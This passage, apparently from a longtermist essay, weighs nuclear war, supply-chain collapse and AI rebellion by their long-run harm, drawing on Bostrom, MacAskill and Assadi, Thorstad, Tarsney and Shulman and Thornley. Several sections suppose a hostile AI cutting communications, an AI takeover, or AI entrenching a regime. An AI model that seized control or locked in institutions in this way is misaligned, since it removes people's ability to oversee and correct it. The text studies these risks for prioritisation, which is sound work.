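Friction might also affect the risk directly. A reader, Charlie Guthmann, suggested that a society with few non-renewable resources would have to live more sustainably and might develop values that made a collapse less likely. Or old nuclear weapons might still be usable while the society struggled to rebuild, which would make a second collapse more likely. Arepo accepted that the inputs could be related but thought it reasonable to treat them as independent at first.

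The model also doesn't include anything that survivors learn. They might know from books which technologies worked, which would reduce friction, and which ones had nearly destroyed their ancestors, which would reduce *r*. If this knowledge helped them get through the dangerous period in a third of the original time, they would face 40 years of danger, as we do now. A collapse followed by certain recovery would then cause no long-run loss in the model, despite the deaths. But survivors might be less cooperative than people today and so face a higher yearly risk.

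A collapse would also be evidence about *r*, which nobody knows. Over the next 40 years, a collapse has about a 4% chance of happening if *r* is 0.1%, and a 48% chance if it is 1.6%. Someone who had thought these two values equally likely should favour the higher one by 12 to 1 after a collapse. The survivors' prospects would then look very poor, but the collapse itself would have caused only part of the drop, because a world with the higher risk had only a 52% chance of success to begin with.

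Michael Dickens, another reader, objected that the apple tree illustrates the wrong part of the argument. If people have eaten the low apples, it is harder to rebuild the ladders, but once the ladders are tall again the problem is over. On this view, scarcity mainly threatens recovery, and it is unclear why it would still slow progress decades after industry has returned. Arepo agreed that the parable had this weakness. One possible answer is that a rebuilt society would still pay more for energy and metals, leaving less to spend on research and space travel. The model depends on the size of that effect, which nobody has measured.

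### What the model leaves out about AI

Arepo concedes that the argument would be irrelevant if AGI arrives in not much more than a decade, drives humanity extinct if it goes wrong, and solves our other problems if it goes well. Civilisation would then have little time to collapse before AGI arrived. The less confident someone is in any of these claims, the more other catastrophes matter. For instance, if a hostile AI would only cause a collapse by shutting down communications, better preparation for recovery would also reduce the harm from AI.

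Dickens thought catastrophes unrelated to AI were unlikely to matter as much as AI, and asked for an explicit comparison. Arepo offered a rough one. If the yearly risk of a collapse were 1% to 2%, the chance of one over the next 10 to 20 years would be 20% to 35%. If a collapse lowered the chance of flourishing by 10% or more, multiplying the two would give a figure larger than relatively optimistic estimates of AI risk and smaller than the most pessimistic ones.

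The lower end of that range is too high. A yearly risk of 1% gives just under a 10% chance of a collapse in 10 years, and 2% gives a 33% chance in 20. Multiplying those chances by a 10% loss gives weights of about 1% to 3.3%, close to the 2.5% for AI in the earlier example. But those yearly risks are 10 to 20 times the 0.1% in Arepo's optimistic case. At 0.1%, the chance of a collapse in the next 20 years is 2%, and even with a 35% loss if it happens, the weight is only 0.7%.

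A higher yearly risk, *r*, makes a collapse more likely and also makes the next time of perils more dangerous. If *r* were halved to 0.05%, the chance of a collapse in 20 years would halve to 1%, and the conditional loss with a friction of 4 would fall from about 0.35 to 0.2, so the weight would drop from 0.7% to 0.2%.

Arepo also lists questions that a proper comparison would have to answer. One is whether an AI transition that went well once would go well again after a collapse. The second society would face the same danger as the first if the result depends mostly on luck, but if it depends mostly on how hard AI systems are to control, one success would be evidence that the problem is manageable and that a repeat would be much less dangerous. Another is whether building a safe AI system ends the danger or only gives people time before they build its successor.

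### A simulation of a thousand years

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for civilisation, each over 1,000 years. They wanted to know how much of that time a civilisation would be technologically active, partly because this affects how likely astronomers are to detect civilisations elsewhere.

Each simulated civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year, while its technology improves at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times with small random changes to most of the inputs.

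"Living with the Land", a future of scarcity and low environmental impact, shows how the rules work. It has 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years before the first collapse. After each collapse, it lies dormant for 100 years and then restarts with a tenth of the original stock, 60 units, which lasts 24 years. Adding up the active years by hand gives 384 out of 1,000, and the simulations gave an average of 38%.

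Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run and were active between 38% and 91% of the time. One authoritarian future collapsed almost ten times on average. Two others never collapsed, but only because Blanco and colleagues gave them no resource depletion or random disasters. The remaining future, in which people merge with their technology, avoided collapse in about two thirds of its runs.

To find out which inputs mattered most, Blanco and colleagues took the seven futures that always collapsed and changed one input at a time:

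- the share of resources available after a collapse, from 10% to 80%
- the amount of resources used each year, from 0.1 to 2.5 units
- the length of the dormant period, from 5 to 100 years
- the yearly chance of a random disaster, from zero to 0.5%

They report that the first two had the largest effects in every future except "Sword of Damocles". That future has enough resources for 1,600 years but a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster, so the disaster rate mattered most. They also found thresholds where a small change in resource use or in the share recovered made a large difference. For example, a civilisation with 600 units does not run out within the 1,000 years if it uses less than 0.6 units a year.

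The order is less firm than this summary suggests. In "Living with the Land", the same rules imply that the active time would rise from 38% to about 70% if the restart began with 80% of resources instead of 10%, and to about 87% if the dormant period lasted 5 years instead of 100. The speed of recovery matters more in that future than the resources that remain, at least over the ranges tested.

Blanco and colleagues also found that the share of technology that survives a collapse had a negligible effect on their simulation's results. This follows from their equations, in which technology doesn't affect how fast people use resources, how soon they recover or how likely a disaster is. The finding therefore gives no reason to think that saving machines and technical knowledge would be pointless. The researchers recommend preserving knowledge and seeds to help survivors rebuild.

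The simulation can't provide a conditional loss for the weight formula either, because every collapse in it ends in recovery and there is no permanent loss to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it, and the share of active years measures only how long collapses last. A civilisation that was active for 38% of a thousand years might still have millions of good years afterwards. The simulation also restores the same fraction of the original stock after every collapse, whereas in Arepo's model each attempt is harder than the last.

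Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs for collapse and recovery are assumptions, not measurements. Their result is most useful as a warning that the rankings from such models can depend on what the modelers assume. The most important factor was resources when they assumed scarcity and the disaster rate when they assumed frequent disasters.

### The inputs that drive the ranking

We can apply a similar test to the comparison between nuclear war and AI. Suppose that a nuclear catastrophe does lasting harm only if it ends industry worldwide. Its weight is then

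chance of the catastrophe × share that end industry × (1 − chance of recovery × prospects kept after recovery)

"Prospects kept" is the chance of a good long-run future after recovery, divided by the chance of one without the catastrophe. In Arepo's optimistic case, it falls from about 65% to 16% as friction rises from 4 to 16.

With the table's illustrative starting values, a nuclear catastrophe has a conditional loss of 0.083 and a weight of about 0.4%. An AI rebellion has a weight of 2.5%, about six times as large. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their starting values.

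| Input | Starting value | Range | AI's weight divided by nuclear war's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe per century | 5% | 1% to 10% | 30 to 3 |
| Share of nuclear catastrophes that end industry worldwide | 20% | 5% to 100% | 24 to 1.2 |
| Chance of recovery | 90% | 50% to 98% | 3.7 to 6.9 |
| Prospects kept after recovery | 65% | 16% to 100% | 2.9 to 25 |
| Chance of an AI rebellion per century | 5% | 1% to 10% | 1.2 to 12 |
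| Conditional loss of an AI rebellion | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.2 to 11 |

The chance of recovery has the smallest effect here only because the starting values assume that a rebuilt society would have much worse prospects. If recovery fully restored those prospects, raising its chance from 50% to 98% would move the ratio from 5 to 125. People who disagree about whether survivors would rebuild industry may therefore need to decide what they expect to happen afterwards before they can tell how much their disagreement matters.

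No single change in the table ranks nuclear war above AI, but combining two changes can. If every nuclear catastrophe ended industry and a rebuilt society kept only 16% of its prospects, nuclear war would have a weight of 4.3%.

The share of nuclear catastrophes that end industry also affects how nuclear war compares with supply-chain collapse. Nuclear war initially had five times the weight because it was five times as likely and both dangers had the same conditional loss. If supply-chain collapse means a worldwide loss of industry from causes other than war, all of its 1% probability leads to a collapse. A fifth of the 5% nuclear risk, also 1%, does the same. The two dangers then have the same weight, about 0.4%, and they stay equal whatever the chance of recovery, unless war also leaves survivors less able to rebuild.

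## Should permanence decide which catastrophes matter most?

In the weight formula, a catastrophe's weight depends only on its effect on humanity's long-run prospects. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would have a weight of zero if the survivors' descendants eventually regained all those prospects. Some philosophers accept this way of setting priorities, at least as a rough guide. Others think it ignores smaller lasting changes, overestimates how much anyone can do for the distant future, or undervalues people alive now.

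### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "maxipok" as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good without favouring their own country or generation. The rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues that under many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. His argument, like Parfit's comparison, relies on the size of the future that a permanent loss would destroy.

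Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. The first cuts the chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion people from 5% to 4%. If such a war has a 2% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, this project lowers existential risk by 0.02 percentage points and saves an expected 50 million lives. The second project cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.03 percentage points, which saves an expected 2.4 million of the eight billion people alive. Under maxipok, the government should choose the second project, although it saves about a twentieth as many people now.

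The rule gives some weight to recoverable disasters, because a war or a collapse may make a later existential catastrophe more likely. But under it, the deaths themselves don't affect the choice.

### Lasting changes that are not drastic

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi accept that the long-run future matters most, but reject maxipok. They divide the benefit of an action into two parts:

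benefit = change in the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe × value of the future if we avoid it + new chance of avoiding it × change in that value

Maxipok is based only on the first part. In the world government example, if the future is worth 100, removing the 1% risk of extinction adds 1 in the first part, and making the future 5% worse subtracts 5 in the second. Under Maxipok, we should still choose the world government, even though it does more harm than good.

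Following Maxipok would rarely lead to this mistake if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and nobody could create one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy" and examine three arguments for it.

The first argument is that any reasonably good civilisation would gradually approach the best one. People might, for example, discover what is truly valuable, or become rich enough to satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of changing his mind. People who wanted to do good could also be wrong about what it is, and spend their wealth on building ever more temples.

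The second argument is that value has an upper limit. A hundred billion people living free and happy lives might already be close to the best possible future, since few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. But suffering seems to have no such limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary widely in how bad they are, and making a terrible one less terrible could matter a great deal.

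The third argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, so a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided. They point out that different groups might divide up space, and if a third of it went to people who used it best, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

These replies make a strict version of Dichotomy hard to believe and increase the weight of catastrophes that people mostly recover from. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe has a 2% chance of destroying all of humanity's prospects and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of leaving institutions that make the whole future 10% worse. If the catastrophe happens, the expected loss is 2% of the future's value counting only total ruin, and 6.9% counting the worse institutions too.

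The same change could give AI even more weight, since AI could make institutions permanent. MacAskill and Assadi consider some form of lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. People might keep control of AI and still use it to entrench a mediocre future.

Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi answer that if only the end of civilisation had permanent effects, the right rule would be to keep civilisation going, whoever runs it. An AI takeover would then not count as a permanent loss, even if it killed every human, because the AI systems would continue civilisation.

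### If another catastrophe is likely to follow

The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much preventing one catastrophe would achieve. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts the ethical assumptions that usually support preventing extinction, but argues that if the risk of extinction stays high, people who survive one danger will probably soon die from another.

Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of going extinct every century, and every century it survives is equally valuable. It has an 80% chance of surviving one century, 64% of surviving two and 51.2% of surviving three. The expected number of further centuries is

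0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.8<sup>3</sup> + … = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

If people eliminated all the risk in this century but none afterwards, the sum would become 1 + 0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + …, which is 5, a gain of only one century. If the risk were 0.1% per century, humanity could expect 999 further centuries, but eliminating this century's risk would still add just one.

Pessimism about the risk can thus weaken the case for prevention. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable strengthens the case, but much less when the risk is high. If value grew with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 50,000 present-day centuries at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5 at 20%.

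A short future also makes temporary disasters matter more relative to permanent ones. A war that halved the value of one century would destroy an eighth as much value as the loss of four centuries, but only one 20-millionth as much as the loss of a billion years.

The main reply is that we are living through a time of perils, after which the risk will fall. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if that is right.

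| Length of the time of perils | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These figures come from Thorstad's table. His text mistakenly gives 160 centuries instead of the 16 given by the table and formula. The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

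Thorstad doubts that either will be true. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser and more united, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most 20 times as much at stake as one of them. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology, and that safety research can create dangers too. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. He also doubts that settling nearby planets would give much protection against a hostile AI or an engineered disease.

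He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by letting a single authority manage all the other risks. This is a serious gap for a comparison that includes AI, because many people who worry about AI also expect it to make civilisation much safer if its development goes well.

Reducing risk now can also be very valuable even if the risk probably won't fall later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk per century drops to 0.1% after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad's argument therefore works only if we are nearly certain that the risk will stay high, and his objections don't justify that certainty.

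### Does our influence fade faster than the future grows?

Even if humanity survives for millions of years, our actions today might make no difference by then. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) compares two ways to spend $1 million. Cash payments to people in extreme poverty would provide about 3,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

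Tarsney deliberately uses a pessimistic estimate for the second option. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to the task for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

Later events could also cancel the benefit. A civilisation that people saved might destroy itself anyway, or another intelligent species might have replaced it if it had died out. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Meanwhile, a civilisation that spreads through space at a constant speed fills a volume that grows with *t*<sup>3</sup>. The benefit at time *t* is then roughly proportional to

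*t*<sup>3</sup> × e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

The second factor always outweighs the first eventually, but the product can become enormous before then. With Tarsney's cautious inputs, work on existential risk is better than cash payments if cancelling events happen less than about once every 5,500 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the threshold is once every 25 million years. Thorstad's constant 20% risk per century corresponds to about one event every 450 years, so cash payments would be much better in both cases.

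The result changes with less cautious inputs. Suppose $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the future solar system held 100 times as much value as the Earth does today. Work on existential risk would then be the better option even if cancelling events came about every 50 years and humanity never settled space.

Tarsney's model also gives a reason to distinguish between lasting changes by how easily they can be undone. Extinction is very hard to undo, whereas rulers can change a constitution. If a difference in institutions had a 1% chance per century of disappearing, it would last 10,000 years on average, or 0.001% of a billion years. The partial losses that MacAskill and Assadi emphasise therefore need something to keep them in place. An AI takeover could keep them in place more easily than a nuclear war could, unless the war helped a regime that later used AI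 to entrench itself.

### Prevention for the sake of people alive now

Governments can justify a lot of prevention without settling these questions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than "hundreds of millions".

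Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Five billion deaths would be at least five ninths of humanity, so if Americans died at the same rate, the measures would save about 180,000 of the 330 million Americans in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would benefit Americans alive in 2025.

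The weak point is the assumption that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. If only Americans already alive are counted, the measures would break even at about 0.077 percentage points, so a somewhat less effective programme would fail the test. But the calculation leaves out people in other countries and the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate.

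Of the itemised spending in that total, more than 90% is on pandemics, with only about $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. At the same value per life, spending $10 billion on either would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by just 1 in 65,000. This is a strong case for trying some inexpensive measures, even if we doubt the estimate for the whole programme.

Shulman and Thornley expect nuclear war to get a higher priority under cost-benefit analysis than under a policy focused on the distant future. They use Ord's estimates, according to which a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

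They think the two policies would still reduce existential risk by almost the same amount, because the first measures taken achieve the most. If a danger has a 1% chance of ending civilisation and each of two measures would halve that chance, the first lowers it by 0.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.25. They also argue that voters would reject a government that demanded extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk.

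Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, similarly argues that most useful measures also benefit people in the near future, or have other advantages such as saving money or improving health. Some measures do depend on concern for later generations. A refuge for a few thousand people would save almost nobody alive today, but its occupants might be able to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

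### How values change the order

The table shows how the three pathways could rank differently by deaths and by long-run loss. The chances and weights come from the earlier illustrative model, in which supply-chain collapse means a worldwide loss of industry. The death tolls are also illustrative.

| | Chance per century | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Long-run weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
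| Nuclear catastrophe | 5% | 2 billion | 100 million | 0.4% |
| Supply-chain collapse | 1% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.4% |
| AI rebellion | 5% | 1 billion | 50 million | 2.5% |

Nuclear war ranks first by expected deaths, but an AI rebellion ranks first by long-run weight. Someone who cares about both has to decide how much the long future is worth compared with the lives of everyone alive today. On these numbers, an AI rebellion ranks above nuclear war if the future is worth more than about 0.3 times as much as those lives. If the chance of an AI rebellion were 1% instead of 5%, the future would have to be worth more than ten times as much as those lives.

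Permanence matters less if future value is discounted. If a world produces the same value every year, a discount rate of 3% a year puts about 95% of its total discounted value in the first century. A war from which people took a hundred years to recover would be almost as bad as one from which they never recovered. Nuclear war and supply-chain collapse would therefore rank higher, while an AI takeover that caused little harm for a century would rank lower. At 0.01% a year, only about 1% of the value falls in the first century, so permanence still matters a great deal.

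There are two reasons to discount future benefits. One is the probability that later people may not exist. An analyst whose model already includes the chance of extinction shouldn't discount for it again. The other is the belief that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later, which many philosophers find hard to justify. But many members of the public seem to discount the future. Baum cites a survey in which people discounted lives saved in 100 years at 8% a year, which means they valued saving one person now as much as saving about 2,200 people then.

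Even without discounting the future, the ranking of catastrophes depends on how we value possible future people. On the total view, a world with more happy people is better, so preventing their existence is a huge loss. Some other views hold that a person who never exists has lost nothing. Extinction is then bad mainly because of the people it kills and the projects it ends, and nuclear war could rank above an AI rebellion.

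Someone can reject the total view and still care how well future people live. If billions of people will exist whether or not a permanent tyranny takes hold, the tyranny could harm far more people than extinction would. An AI takeover that kept people alive in misery could then be worse than one that killed everyone, and a collapse followed by centuries of poverty would also matter more. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may agree.

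Caution about tiny probabilities affects the order less directly. Tarsney finds that even very sceptical assumptions can favour work on existential risk if they leave a small chance of an enormous future. For example, he assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one-in-a-million chance that each star will support as many as 10<sup>25</sup> happy lives. When he combines these with similarly small chances of great stability and fast expansion, the $1 million spent on existential risk has at least 14 billion times the expected value of the cash payments. He worries that relying on expected value in this way is fanatical.

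Ignoring very small chances would shift weight from the long future to immediate deaths. AI and nuclear war would still matter, because a 5% or even a 0.1% chance of disaster is too large to ignore on these grounds. Ignoring small chances could also lead groups to make bad decisions. If 10,000 donors could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, together they could reduce it by one percentage point, but each donor would ignore their own chance of making a difference.

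### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Two people with the same values can rank the pathways differently because they disagree about how often survivors rebuild, whether people could reverse an AI takeover, or how quickly institutional differences fade. Thorstad's dispute with those who believe we are living through a temporary "time of perils" is also mainly factual. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and asks whether the risk will fall.

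Shulman and Thornley take the opposite approach. They take most of their risk estimates from writers who care about the distant future, but they show that many of the same measures are worth funding even if future generations don't count at all. Research on nuclear winter or computer chips can't settle whether future generations count, or whether a later life matters less than an earlier one.

The dispute over maxipok involves a factual question, whether civilisations tend to become alike, and a moral one, whether value has an upper limit. Tarsney's comparison also combines facts and values, because it depends on the actual rate of cancelling events and on a value judgement about gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous future.
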